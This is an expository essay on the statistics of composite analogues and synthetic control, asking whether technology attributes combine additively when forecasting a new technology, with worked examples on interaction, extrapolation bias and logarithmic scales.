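# Whether technology attributes combine additively in a composite historical analogue

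## What a composite analogue is and what it assumes about attributes

A composite analogue is an artificial precedent that a forecaster makes by taking a weighted average of several past cases, choosing the weights so that the average resembles the new case. For a new technology, the past cases are older technologies, and the forecast might concern how fast the new one will spread, how many states or firms will hold it, how much harm it will do, or how long governments will take to regulate it. The method assumes that a technology's attributes combine additively, and critics doubt this for technologies that bring together two dangerous attributes for the first time.

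### Why average past cases

A new technology has no record of its own to extrapolate from. People who forecast the sales of new products face the same problem, and *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, describes a common remedy, which is to borrow a growth curve from similar products. The simplest way to do this is to pick one precedent. *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) describes managers who had to predict whether satellite television subscriptions in the 1990s would grow more like colour television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s, and who chose cable.

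People who pick a single precedent tend to choose one that is recent or easy to recall, and any single history contains accidents that will not repeat. Goodwin and colleagues tested averaging several cases instead, using 23 consumer electronics products from before 1995 to forecast the yearly sales of 21 later ones. They fitted the Bass model, a standard equation for how a product spreads, to each older product. Its parameter p covers buyers who act on their own, and q covers buyers who imitate others. Averaging the parameters of several older products gave smaller errors than using the single most similar product, but averaging more than five or six added little, and errors stayed high under every method.

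Some forecasters had already gone further and weighted the precedents. *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* (Albers, 2004) describes how Bayus forecast the market for high-definition television in 1993. He sorted past products into clusters by their sales and price histories, then asked managers what mixture of clusters would best characterise the new product. This mixture was effectively a composite analogue, though it was not called one.

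### Where the weights come from

A more exact method, which economists call synthetic control, comes from policy evaluation. An analyst wants to know what would have happened in a state or country without some law or event, finds no other place quite like it, and builds a stand-in from a weighted average of several. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) applies this method to California, which adopted a large tobacco control programme in 1988. The donor pool (the set of cases that can receive weight) held 38 states without a comparable programme, but only Colorado, Connecticut, Montana, Nevada and Utah received any weight. In 1988 cigarette sales were 90.1 packs per person in California and 91.6 in the synthetic California, compared with an average of 114.2 across the 38 states. By 2000 California's sales were about 26 packs per person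 below those of the synthetic California, and that gap is the estimated effect of the programme.

*Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) shows why a mixture can match a target more closely than the best single match does. Of 16 industrial countries, Austria most resembled West Germany before reunification, but Austria scored 74.6 on an index of openness to trade and West Germany scored 56.8. A weighted average of Austria (0.42), the United States (0.22), Japan (0.16), Switzerland (0.11) and the Netherlands (0.09) scores 56.9. Its income per head is also within a few dollars of West Germany's, while Austria's is about a thousand dollars lower.

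Both studies estimate what would have happened in the past under different conditions, whereas a technology forecaster wants to predict the future. Statisticians have begun to adapt the method to forecasting. *From Control to Treatment* (Shen, 2026) forecasts how a unit would fare under an intervention it has not yet experienced, by combining donor weights with the later paths of donors that did experience it. The paper applies this to the opening of American football stadiums during the 2020 season. The software package *postshock* (2026) applies the idea to sudden shocks. One demonstration uses three earlier episodes to forecast a single day's closing price for Apple shares, and is presented with the caveat that it does not establish any general predictive superiority.

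A forecaster may find fewer relevant donors for a technology than for a state or country, perhaps only a handful. The main safeguard of synthetic control is a composite that closely tracks the target's own outcome over a long period before the event, and Abadie ties the method's credibility largely to this fit. California had 19 years of such data and West Germany had 30. A technology that has barely appeared has almost none, so the forecaster has to match on attributes alone and cannot check the match against history.

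The attributes are also more subjective. Statistical agencies publish income per head, but nobody publishes an annual series for how destructive a technology could be, so analysts have to score it by judgement. They also have to judge how much each attribute matters. Abadie and Shang (2026), in *Synthetic Control*, note that this choice can reflect a subjective assessment, though analysts often base it on the target's earlier outcomes, which a new technology doesn't have.

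### Building a composite

The forecaster first chooses the outcome to forecast and lists the attributes that plausibly drive it. Next, the forecaster selects a donor pool. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Donor Set Selection in Synthetic Controls*, repeat earlier advice that a compact set of closely comparable donors can reduce error. The forecaster then scores every donor and the new case on the same scales.

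In an invented example, a forecaster wants to predict how many years a new home appliance will take to reach half of all households. The forecaster scores the appliance 6 out of 10 for price and 6 for difficulty of installation, and has three older appliances to use as analogues.

| | Price score | Installation score | Weight | Years to reach half of households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance A | 8 | 4 | 0.25 | 12 |
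| Appliance B | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 8 |
| Appliance C | 6 | 8 | 0.50 | 16 |
| Composite | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 13 |

To choose the weights, the forecaster takes the gap on each attribute between the new case's score and the weighted average of the donors' scores, squares it, and multiplies it by the attribute's importance. The best weights minimise the sum of these terms. Here the sum is zero, because the weighted average equals the new case's score of 6 on both attributes. With real cases some gap usually remains, and Abadie advises against using the method if the gap is large.

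The weights can never be negative and must always add up to one. If negative weights were allowed, the composite could fall outside the range of the donor pool. Ordinary regression allows this without making it obvious. Abadie calculates the weights that a regression implies for West Germany and finds negative ones on Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain.

In the last step the forecaster applies the same weights to the donors' outcomes. A quarter of 12, a quarter of 8 and half of 16 add up to 13 years. None of the three appliances matches the new one. A is more expensive, B is cheaper, and C is harder to install than A, B or the new product. The composite matches because these differences cancel out. Applying the same weights to the outcomes assumes that the differences cancel out there too, and the forecast of 13 years is sound only if they do.

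### When mismatches cancel

Two attributes are additive when each shifts the outcome by the same amount whatever the level of the other. Suppose the outcome is a taxi fare, and the attributes are the length of the ride and the number of suitcases. If every suitcase adds £2 to the fare however long the ride, distance and luggage are additive. But if a mile costs more after midnight, distance and time of day interact, because the effect of an extra mile depends on the hour.

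A weighted average of donors can also produce only certain attribute profiles, just as mixing red and white paint can produce any shade of pink but never green. The convex hull of the donors is the set of attribute profiles that some weighted average of them can produce.

The last step needs slightly more than additivity. Kellogg, Mogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Matching and Synthetic Control to Tradeoff Biases From Extrapolation and Interpolation*, prove that a synthetic control with perfectly matched attributes is free of this kind of error only if the expected outcome is linear in the attributes. Linearity means that the attributes' effects add up and that each step along a scale changes the expected outcome by the same amount. Abadie and colleagues give an example with a single attribute. A state that is 65 per cent White and one that is 95 per cent White average out to 80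 per cent, and their average outcome will approximate that of a state that is 80 per cent White if the outcome changes roughly in a straight line with racial composition. If the relation is strongly curved, the approximation may be poor, even though there is no second attribute to interact with.

Two attributes that matter for dangerous technologies are destructive ceiling, the most harm a single use can do, and copying cost, the cost of making one more working instance once the first exists. Nuclear weapons have a very high ceiling and are hard to copy, because each new warhead needs scarce fissile material and the means to work it. Ordinary software has a low ceiling and costs almost nothing to copy. A third technology might combine the riskier level of each attribute, making it as destructive as a warhead and as easy to copy as a file. Some people expect advanced artificial intelligence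 to have this profile.

A forecaster who uses only nuclear weapons and software as donors cannot build a composite that is both highly destructive and easy to copy, because that profile lies outside the donors' convex hull. Equal weights give a technology that is moderately destructive and moderately hard to copy. Shifting weight towards nuclear weapons makes the composite more destructive but also harder to copy, and shifting it towards software makes it easier to copy but less destructive. Adding donors helps only if they lie in the direction of the target profile. If the new technology is at the extreme of both scales, no average can match it exactly unless one of the donors is already there.

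How much the additivity assumption matters depends on the outcome. Speed of spread might be close to additive. Cheap copying speeds up a technology's spread, and a high ceiling on damage slows it by a more or less separate amount because it invites controls. The number of holders could also be additive, or it could depend on whether controls work at all once copying is cheap. Total harm looks more like a product of the two attributes, since the damage from one use multiplies with the number of people able to use the technology. The time until regulation could fit either pattern. Governments may respond to the ceiling alone, or they may find a dangerous technology simple to regulate while it is scarce and very difficult once it is widespread. These are guesses about mechanisms, and a forecaster would need evidence for each outcome separately.

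A composite forecast can depend on which numbers are averaged. Albers warned that when a forecaster averages the parameters of several Bass curves, the averages may no longer fit together. Two of the curves he plots show the problem. The Bass formula puts peak sales about 6 periods after launch when p is 0.03 and q is 0.40, and about 18 periods after launch when p is 0.005 and q is 0.20. Averaging the two peak times gives 12 periods, but averaging the parameters first gives about 9. The donors and equal weights are the same in both calculations, and the forecasts differ because the timing of the peak is not linear in p and q. Albers proposed averaging direct descriptions of the curve instead, such as the period in which sales peak.

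### The objection and two replies

The objection to composite analogues is that they miss interactions between attributes. On this view, nuclear weapons have spread slowly because they are hard to make and require large facilities that other governments can watch. Software has spread freely, and societies have tolerated it because one bad program could do only limited damage. A technology that could do great damage and was easy to copy would have neither limit, so averaging the two histories would forecast an outcome that the technology would not produce. This objection combines two problems. The first is that attributes interact, so even a composite with the right scores could forecast the wrong outcome, which statisticians call interpolation bias. The second is that no past case has this combination of attributes, so the composite cannot reach the right scores, which leads to extrapolation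 bias.

When attributes interact, a forecaster can allow for this in the matching, either by favouring donors that individually resemble the new case over very different donors whose differences cancel out, or by scoring a combination of attributes as an attribute in its own right. Kellogg and colleagues blend synthetic control with matching on the nearest cases, and *Caliper Synthetic Matching* (2024) limits how far apart the cases in an average may be. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that forecasts from the nearest analogues outperformed linear regression in two earlier studies because similarity may depend on a complex interaction of attributes that a linear combination cannot express.

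The other reply is that interactions are rare, or at least small compared with the separate effects of each attribute. On this view, most outcomes are close enough to additive for an average to work, and the nuclear and software example is a striking exception. A rule that ignores modest interactions may also do better than one that estimates them, because six or seven donors are hardly enough to estimate the effects of single attributes, let alone pairs.

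## When averaging past cases gives the wrong answer

Kellogg and colleagues give a formula that separates a composite's extrapolation bias from its interpolation bias. For a technology that is both destructive and easy to copy, the formula implies that the composite forecast would be wrong even if the two attributes did not interact.

### Splitting the error

Take the error of a composite to be the target's true expected outcome minus the forecast, so that a positive error means the forecast was too low. Kellogg and colleagues bring in one further quantity, which is the outcome that a single technology would have if its attributes were exactly the composite's averages. The error then has two parts:

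- Extrapolation bias is the target's true outcome minus the outcome of that in-between technology.
- Interpolation bias is the outcome of the in-between technology minus the weighted average of the donors' outcomes.

Extrapolation bias and interpolation bias add up to the whole error, because the intermediate quantity they share cancels. Extrapolation bias is zero when the composite's attributes match the target's, but interpolation bias can remain even then. If the outcome is linear in the attributes, interpolation bias is zero for every choice of weights. Otherwise, it can also be zero for particular weights when errors in opposite directions offset each other.

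The formula omits luck, which makes each donor's recorded outcome differ from its expected outcome. Averaging only partly removes these chance differences. If they are independent and equally large, an equal average of three past technologies still has about 58 per cent of the noise of a single one.

### A matched composite with an interaction

Suppose a is a technology's destructive ceiling and b is its ease of copying, both scored from 0 to 1. Ease of copying is copying cost reversed, so 1 is the dangerous end of both scales. In this invented example, total harm on an arbitrary scale equals 10a + 10b + 20ab. Each attribute alone contributes at most 10, and the combination of the two contributes at most 20 more.

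Write ā and b̄ for the weighted averages of the donors' scores. A technology with exactly those scores would have an outcome of 10ā + 10b̄ + 20āb̄. The weighted average of the donors' own outcomes is 10ā + 10b̄ plus 20 times the weighted average of ab. Subtracting the second expression from the first removes the terms in 10 and leaves

interpolation bias = 20 × (āb̄ − weighted average of ab) = −20 × weighted covariance of a and b.

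The weighted covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is negative when donors that score high on one attribute tend to score low on the other.

When attributes interact, a weighted average of past cases can give the wrong forecast even if it matches the target on every attribute. Suppose a technology's outcome is 10x + 10y + 20xy, where x and y are its scores on two attributes. If nuclear weapons score (1, 0) and software scores (0, 1), each has an outcome of 10. For a target at (0.5, 0.5), equal weights match both attributes exactly, so the forecast is 10, but the true outcome is 5 + 5 + 5, or 15. The missing 5 equals −20 times the covariance of the two attributes across the past cases, which is −0.25.

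Other donors could match the same target and produce a different error:

| Donors, equally weighted | Weighted covariance | Forecast | True outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | −0.25 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.25 | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| All four | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The interaction is equally strong in every row. So a forecaster who knows that two attributes interact can't tell whether a particular composite is too low, too high or right without checking which donors have the most weight.

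The error also depends on how far the donors are from the target. If we replace the two extreme donors with technologies at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), which each have an outcome of 14.8, the forecast is 14.8 and the error is 0.2. These donors are five times closer to the target than the extreme ones, and the error is 25 times smaller.

### Curved outcomes

An outcome can also be non-linear in a single attribute. Engelbrektson (2021) argues in *Why Synthetic Control estimators are biased and what to do about it* that synthetic control is generally biased when the outcome is not a linear function of the attributes, even if the attributes match perfectly.

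Engelbrektson's simplest example has one attribute, and the outcome is its square. The target scores 2, so its true outcome is 4. The donors score 1 and 3, so their outcomes are 1 and 9. Equal weights match the target's score but give a forecast of 5. Weights of 0.625 and 0.375 give the correct forecast of 4, but the composite then scores 1.75, and no weights match both the target's score and its outcome.

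The algebra is the same as for an interaction, with variance in place of covariance. The error of −1 is minus the weighted variance of the donors' scores. If a donor that scores 4 (with an outcome of 16) replaces the one that scores 3, weights of two thirds and one third still match the target's score. The variance is now 2, so the forecast rises to 6 and the error doubles to −2.

According to Engelbrektson, the bias grows with the strength of the curve, the size of the target's score and the distance between the target and the individual donors. The analyst can control only the distance. The claim about the size of the score is too general. It holds when the outcome is the cube of the score, where moving the target and both donors up by 10 raises the bias from 6 to 36. When the outcome is the square of the score, the same move leaves the bias at 1.

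The claim of general bias is also too broad. Engelbrektson allows one exception, a donor identical to the target, in which case nobody needs a composite. That is the only exception for a single attribute whose curve bends the same way throughout, because every mixture of different donors then misses in the same direction, but not for every interaction. The four donors in the last row of the table above together match the target's attributes and its outcome, though none of them resembles the target.

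Engelbrektson advises reporting how far the individual donors are from the target as well as how close their average is. In one calculation for California, average cigarette sales before the tobacco programme were 117.66 packs per person, and the synthetic California matched this almost exactly, at 117.67. But the states that made it up differed from California by a weighted average of 56.58 packs, which a forecaster could not tell from the averages alone.

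Noise can hide the problem. In a second version of the squared example, luck adds 1 to the outcomes of the target and the low donor and takes 1 from the high donor, so the outcomes become 5, 2 and 8. Equal weights now reproduce both the target's score and its outcome, although the underlying relation is just as curved. More generally, *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) calls it "overly optimistic at best" to treat a good fit to the past as evidence that the composite represents the missing case. In a placebo test, which forecasts a case whose true outcome is known, Kellogg and colleagues fitted income per head in Andalusia to within $3 over the 1960s, then missed by about $500 a year afterwards.

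### No donor with both attributes

If the target scores 1 on both attributes, no mixture of nuclear weapons and software can match its profile. The target's true outcome is 40, but the forecast is 10 whatever the weights, because both donors have an outcome of 10.

With equal weights, the composite's profile is (0.5, 0.5), and a real technology with that profile would have an outcome of 15. The total error of 30 consists of 25 from extrapolation bias (40 minus 15) and 5 from interpolation bias (15 minus 10).

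Removing the interaction from the formula, so that the outcome is just 10a + 10b, gives a useful comparison:

| Target at (1, 1), equal weights | With interaction | Without interaction |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 40 | 20 |
| Composite forecast | 10 | 10 |
| Extrapolation bias | 25 | 10 |
| Interpolation bias | 5 | 0 |
| Total error | 30 | 10 |

Even when the attributes are additive, the forecast is half the true value, because the composite has only half of each attribute and so only half of the harm. Missed interactions don't explain this shortfall, since additive attributes don't interact.

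The interaction accounts for 20 of the 30 points of error, but only 5 of them appear as interpolation bias. The other 15 count as extrapolation bias, because the interaction is much stronger at (1, 1) than at (0.5, 0.5), where the composite sits. Treating the 5 points as the full error from ignoring the interaction would understate that error by a factor of four. These proportions depend on the invented coefficients. If the interaction term were 2ab, the error would be 12 points, and 10 of them would remain without any interaction.

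The case for looking for the missing donor first is that finding one would solve both problems. A past technology at (1, 1) would receive all the weight, and the forecast would be right apart from chance variation, however strongly the attributes interact. Even an imperfect precedent at (0.8, 0.8), with an outcome of 28.8, would cut the error from 30 to about 11 if used alone. Proving that the attributes are additive would still leave an error of 10 that the composite could not remove.

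The error from averaging depends on both attributes pushing the outcome in the same direction. Speed of spread may be different, if easy copying raises it and a high ceiling lowers it. Suppose speed is 20 − 10a + 10b, where a is 1 for a technology with a high ceiling, b is 1 for one that is easy to copy, and each is otherwise 0. Nuclear weapons then score 10, software scores 30, and a technology with both attributes scores 20. An equally weighted composite of nuclear weapons and software also scores 20, because it halves two effects that cancel out. The match is accidental and other weights would spoil it, but a composite that is badly wrong about total harm could still be fairly accurate about speed.

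Targets usually lack a precedent. Abadie notes that they typically fall outside the donors' convex hull in practice, and that the problem gets worse as the number of attributes grows. West Germany was slightly outside the hull of the 16 countries in its donor pool.

A new technology can easily fall outside the hull when the pool is small, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there are six donors and the new technology is no more unusual than they are. It has a 2 in 7 chance of being the highest or lowest of the seven on any one attribute, which is enough to put it outside the hull. With five unrelated attributes, the chance that it is highest or lowest on at least one is 81 per cent. With 38 donors, as in the California study, the chance is 23 per cent. The chance is higher for advanced AI, since people want a composite for it precisely because its scores are unusual.

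Checking each attribute separately can miss the problem. With a third donor at (0, 0), a technology that is harmless and hard to copy, a target at (0.6, 0.6) has both scores well within the donors' range of 0 to 1. It is still outside the hull, because its scores add up to 1.2 and no donor's add up to more than 1.

Abadie also points out that when a target lies outside the hull, the number of donors with positive weight is generally no greater than the number of attributes. A forecaster who scores technologies only on destructive ceiling and copying cost would therefore base the forecast for such a target on at most two past cases. Adding attributes brings in more donors but makes the target harder to match. Adding very different technologies to the pool enlarges the hull, but it also allows weight on distant donors, and interpolation bias grows with distance.

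### Fitting an additive model instead

A forecaster could drop the rule against negative weights and fit an ordinary regression, which estimates a separate effect for each attribute and adds them up. With donors at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and outcomes of 10, 10 and 0, the regression fits exactly, and each attribute adds 10. It therefore forecasts 20 for a technology at (1, 1).

The regression in effect gives nuclear weapons and software a weight of 1 each and the harmless technology a weight of −1, so its forecast is higher than any donor's outcome. If there is no interaction, the forecast is right. If the interaction is 20ab, the forecast is 20 points too low, compared with 30 for the composite. The regression removes the error that the missing donor would cause in an additive world, but not the error from the interaction.

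The three donors also provide no information about the interaction, because the product ab is zero for all of them. An interaction coefficient of 0, 20 or −200 fits them equally well. A donor with a little of both attributes would provide only a little information. Suppose one scores 0.3 and 0.4, so that ab is 0.12. A 1-point error in measuring its outcome would change the estimated interaction by about 8 points, and the forecast at (1, 1) by the same amount.

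Whether the regression is more accurate than the composite depends on the direction of the interaction. If the two attributes together cause less harm than the sum of their separate effects, the regression may overestimate harm by more than the composite underestimates it. In this example, the two methods are equally accurate when the coefficient on ab is −5, and the composite is closer when the coefficient is lower. The regression also matches the target's attributes perfectly however dissimilar the donors are, so its fit gives no warning of a possible error. The composite leaves a visible gap, which here is half a point on each attribute.

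Some recent methods combine the two, starting from a composite and using a fitted regression to correct for the remaining mismatch. *Targeted Synthetic Control Method* (2026) describes how this correction can move the forecast outside the range of the donors' outcomes. In the two-attribute example, it would add a total of 10 for the missing halves of the two attributes, raising the forecast from 10 to 20, the same as the regression. The paper also notes that errors in the regression bias any forecast that relies on extrapolating it to the target. With six or seven past technologies, those errors would be large.

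### Technologies as averages of smaller parts

There is a good argument that the nonlinear behaviour of individuals does not matter when economists apply synthetic control to states and countries. Shi, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) observe in *On the Assumptions of Synthetic Control Methods* that a state's smoking rate is an average over its residents. If the residents are sorted into types by everything that influences smoking, such as age, income and education, the state's rate is each type's average consumption multiplied by its share of the population, summed over the types. That sum is linear in the shares, even if smoking varies irregularly with age. A mixture of other states that reproduces California's shares therefore also reproduces California's smoking rate.

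The argument requires that people of a given type smoke the same amount on average in every state, and that the shares of the types that distinguish the states stay constant over time. Every type found in the target state must also be found in at least one donor state, and there must be at least as many donor states as distinguishing types.

Shi and colleagues tested this on simulated data with one target group and five donor groups, sampling 2,000 individuals per group in each period and using non-linear rules for individual behaviour. The method predicted the target group's average outcome well but failed for the median, because medians do not add up across types. Prediction errors rose sharply once there were more distinguishing types than donors. Errors on the data used for fitting rose much more slowly, so an analyst could not have judged the danger from the fit.

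The choice of attributes to match on also matters when scoring technologies. For example, the percentage of young adults in a state is a suitable attribute, but the average age may not be. A state where everyone is 40 has the same average age as one where half the people are 20 and half are 60, but their residents may smoke very different amounts. In the simulations, matching on averages of this kind raised the squared prediction error from 0.14 to 0.24 but hardly changed the fit to the earlier data.

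The argument applies to units that are averages over smaller parts, such as states. Zeitler, Vlontzos and Gilligan-Lee (2023), in *Non-parametric identifiability and sensitivity analysis of synthetic control models*, give patients as an example of units to which it doesn't apply. So a forecaster has to decide whether a technology is more like a state or a patient in this respect.

Some technologies do resemble a state. Software is a population of programs, and the harm it does in a year is the sum of the harm done by each one. Suppose that every instance of a technology has its own scores for destructiveness and ease of copying, and that 10a + 10b + 20ab gives the harm per instance. Three technologies could then all have an average score of 0.5 on both attributes:

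| What the instances are like | Average harm per instance |
|---|---|
| Half are destructive only, half are easy to copy only | 10 |
| All are moderately destructive and moderately easy to copy | 15 |
| Half are both destructive and easy to copy, half are neither | 20 |

The equal composite of nuclear weapons and software describes the technology in the top row, a mixed stock of warheads and ordinary programs, and its forecast of 10 is correct for that technology. But people who worry about a destructive technology that copies like software mean one whose single instances have both properties. An average score can't distinguish these two cases.

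The argument from smaller parts allows for nonlinear outcomes and interactions between attributes, but it also requires every type in the target to occur in some donor. That condition fails if every instance of the new technology is both destructive and easy to copy, and no instance of any past technology was both.

Nazaret, Shi and Blei (2023), in *On the Misspecification of Linear Assumptions in Synthetic Control*, consider the matching requirement unlikely to hold in practice, especially with few donors or with causes such as income that vary continuously. They show that when it fails, the forecast error can't exceed the steepest rate at which the outcome changes with the attributes, multiplied by the distance between the target's mix of parts and the composite's. Small mismatches therefore cause small errors, which is reassuring for a state that closely resembles its neighbours. The technology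 at (1, 1) differs from each of its two donors by a full step in one attribute, from 0 to 1. That step changes the outcome by 30 when the other attribute is already at 1, so the bound is 30, which is also the actual error.

The outcome must also be an average, and many outcomes that technology forecasters care about are not. The appliance example used the years a product takes to reach half of all households, which is a median across households, and the method failed for medians in Shi and colleagues' simulations. The share of households that own the product after ten years would be more suitable. The worst single incident a technology causes is a maximum. The time until a government regulates a technology depends on one political decision about the technology as a whole, so there are no parts to average.

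Averaging can give the wrong answer even for the share of households that own a product. It assumes that a household's behaviour depends only on its own type. But imitators in the Bass model also respond to how many people already own the product, so two identical households could behave differently in the histories of two technologies. The same problem arises with weapons if states acquire them in response to their rivals.

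Where the argument does apply, it still assumes linearity, but in a different place. *Cautionary Tales on Synthetic Controls in Survival Analyses* (2023) points out that Shi and colleagues' result relies on individuals adding up linearly into groups. Zeitler and colleagues describe a method that doesn't assume linearity. It treats the donors' outcomes as indirect measurements of the hidden causes that the donors share with the target, and learns a function, which can be curved, that connects those outcomes to the target's. Analysts have to learn that function from a period in which they can observe both the donors and the target, and it must stay the same afterwards, so the method doesn't help with a technology that has no track record.

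## Whether a logarithmic scale removes the interaction

Whether two attributes interact depends on how the forecaster measures the outcome. Some interactions disappear when the forecaster uses the logarithm of each outcome, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Someone defending composite analogues could therefore take logarithms before averaging, but for a technology that is both destructive and easy to copy, this can remove the interaction completely without changing the forecast's error.

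### Interactions that depend on the scale

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give the example of a driver with 100 kilometres to cover. Speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometres per hour saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. The two gains are equal when measured as speed but very different when measured as journey time.

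*Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. Statisticians commonly use logarithms or powers, sometimes after adding a constant. The interaction in the invented formula for total harm, 10a + 10b + 20ab, is removable. Adding 5 to the formula gives 5 × (1 + 2a) × (1 + 2b), and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. So log(harm + 5) is additive in destructive ceiling and ease of copying, although harm itself is not.

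A logarithmic scale doesn't repair the composite. When the target scored 0.5 on both attributes, its true outcome was 15, while the two donors, nuclear weapons and software, each had an outcome of 10. Because the donors' outcomes are equal, their average is 10 on any scale. The logarithmic scale makes the attributes additive but not linear, because a now enters as the logarithm of 1 + 2a. The forecaster could make the relationship linear by rescoring the attributes in the same way, but the equal mixture of donors would then score 0.55 on each attribute and the target 0.69. The forecast would still be 5 too low, and the whole error would count as extrapolation bias.

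Real data can also support opposite conclusions on different scales. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a Swedish study of lung cancer in which smokers had 21.7 times the risk of people exposed to neither tobacco nor asbestos, and non-smokers exposed to asbestos had 10.2 times the risk. For people exposed to both, adding the two effects gives a predicted relative risk of 30.9, and multiplying them gives 221.3. The observed figure was 43.1, which was significantly below the multiplicative prediction but differed from the additive one by an amount that could have been due to chance. The two hazards therefore appear additive on one scale and interact negatively on the other, and the reviewers note that biological knowledge rarely settles which scale is right.

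According to *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014), two factors that both affect an outcome must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. If two attributes interact on some scale, we therefore learn little more than that both affect the outcome. The number of experiments that find interactions also depends partly on the scales the experimenters used.

### Interactions that reverse direction

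The usual transformations preserve the order of outcomes. If an attribute raises the outcome for some cases and lowers it for others, it will do so on every such scale, so none of these transformations can make its effect the same for all cases. Berrington de González and Cox illustrate this with a British study of one type of hormone replacement therapy. Among women with a body mass index below 25, users had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer that non-users had. Among women with an index of 30 or more, users had 0.67 times the risk.

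Berrington de González and Cox consider such reversals relatively rare. Wagenmakers and colleagues looked at 66 statistically significant interactions in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as reversals. In nearly half of the cases, the articles gave too little detail, so the team had to judge from a plot. The sample also comes from a single psychology journal, so it is weak evidence about technologies.

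A reversal is conceivable for the speed at which a technology spreads. Easy copying would help a harmless tool spread faster, but it might alarm governments into suppressing a very destructive one early, so that it spread more slowly than a technology that was hard to copy. This is speculative, but if it happened, taking logarithms would not remove the interaction. A reversal is harder to imagine for potential harm, since more holders would rarely make a technology less dangerous.

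### Harm per use times number of holders

Suppose a technology's potential harm is the number of people who would die if every holder used it once and no two holders killed the same person. The figures below are illustrative, and the logarithms are base 10, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3.

| | Deaths per use | Holders | Potential deaths | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive donor | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 million | 6 + 1 = 7 |
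| Easily copied donor | 10 | 1,000,000 | 10 million | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| New technology | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 6 + 6 = 12 |

The number of holders and the deaths per use interact strongly when the forecaster counts deaths. Going from 10 holders to 1,000,000 adds about 10 million potential deaths if each use kills 10 people, and almost 1 trillion if each use kills a million. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the same increase adds 5 in both cases, so the two attributes no longer interact.

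The composite forecast is still 10 million on a logarithmic scale. The arithmetic average of 10 million and 10 million is 10 million, whatever the weights. The geometric average, found by averaging the logarithms and converting back, is also 10 million because both logarithms are 7. Both forecasts are too low by a factor of 100,000. An average on any other order-preserving scale, once converted back, also lies between the lowest and highest donor outcomes. The forecasts are wrong because no donor has both attributes, and changing the scale doesn't fix that.

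Taking logarithms does change how the error divides between interpolation bias and extrapolation bias. With equal weights, the composite averages about 500,000 deaths per use and 500,000 holders. A technology with those scores could kill 250 billion people, so interpolation bias accounts for about 250 billion of the error and extrapolation bias for the other 750 billion. In logarithms, the composite scores 3.5 on each attribute, and a technology with those scores has an outcome of 7, which equals the forecast. Interpolation bias is therefore zero, and the entire error of 5 is extrapolation bias.

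Logarithms do help a method that can go beyond the donors' outcomes. Suppose we also have a harmless donor with 10 holders and 10 deaths per use, for 100 potential deaths. An additive regression on deaths adds the two large donors' outcomes, subtracts the harmless donor's, and forecasts about 20 million for the new technology. The same regression on base-10 logarithms gives 7 + 7 − 2 = 12, or 1 trillion, which is correct only because the product rule continues to hold far beyond any of the donors.

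A forecaster who was sure of the product rule could multiply deaths per use by the number of holders, and wouldn't need donors for total harm. The number of holders is usually the unknown, and past technologies might help forecast it. But it may depend on deaths per use, because governments guard destructive technologies more closely. If so, the forecaster can't take the number of holders from software and the deaths per use from nuclear weapons and treat them as independent.

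### A limit on total harm

The world's population is about 8 billion, so a trillion deaths is impossible. Capping potential deaths at 8 billion lowers the new technology's logarithm from 12 to 9.9. The additive prediction in logarithms is still 12, so the cap creates an interaction of −2.1 on the log scale. Counted in deaths, the interaction is still positive, because 8 billion is far more than the 20 million predicted by adding the separate effects.

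VanderWeele and Knol describe the same pattern in another study of smoking and asbestos. People exposed to both had a 4.5 per cent risk of lung cancer. Adding the separate effects predicts about 1.5 per cent, and multiplying them predicts about 5.8 per cent.

With the limit in place, the regression on logarithms overestimates potential deaths by a factor of 125, while the composite underestimates them by a factor of 800. The regression is closer, but its error is now in the other direction. Taking logarithms assumes that each tenfold increase in holders always multiplies harm by ten, but deaths cannot exceed the world's population.

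No order-preserving transformation can remove an interaction caused by a strict limit. If each use kills a million people, 100,000 holders could already kill everyone, so increasing the number to 1,000,000 adds no potential deaths. If each use kills 10 people, the same increase raises potential deaths tenfold, from 1 million to 10 million. To remove the interaction, a scale would have to treat no change and a tenfold change as equal. Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction "borderline nonremovable" when one factor has no effect at some level of the other. They separate such cases from clear reversals because it is hard to show that an effect is exactly zero, especially when outcomes are close to a ceiling.

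A gradual limit on total deaths is easier to transform. Suppose each use would kill a million people chosen at random, but an earlier use may already have killed some of them. Each use then leaves the same fraction of the remaining population alive, and taking logarithms twice gives a scale on which deaths per use and number of holders combine additively. On that scale, though, a technology that could kill everyone a hundred times over scores much higher than one that could do so ten times over, although the death tolls would be almost the same. Berrington de González and Cox consider additivity useful, but think it a mistake to achieve it with a scale that is very hard to interpret.

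### Converting a logarithmic forecast back

The examples so far leave out chance, which causes another problem when a forecaster converts logarithms back to ordinary units. In *Cautionary Tales on Synthetic Controls in Survival Analyses*, Curth and colleagues studied this problem for survival times, such as how long patients live after an operation. They assumed a common model in which the logarithm of survival time is a linear function of a patient's attributes plus a chance term.

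If the composite matches the patient's attributes perfectly, averaging the donors' log times gives an unbiased forecast of the patient's log time, but converting it back underestimates the average time. Survival times are skewed, so a few very long survivors raise the average, and they raise it more when times vary more widely. Averaging several donors partly cancels chance differences, so the composite varies less than a real patient and its average is lower. If the chance term is normal with variance σ², the composite's variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights.

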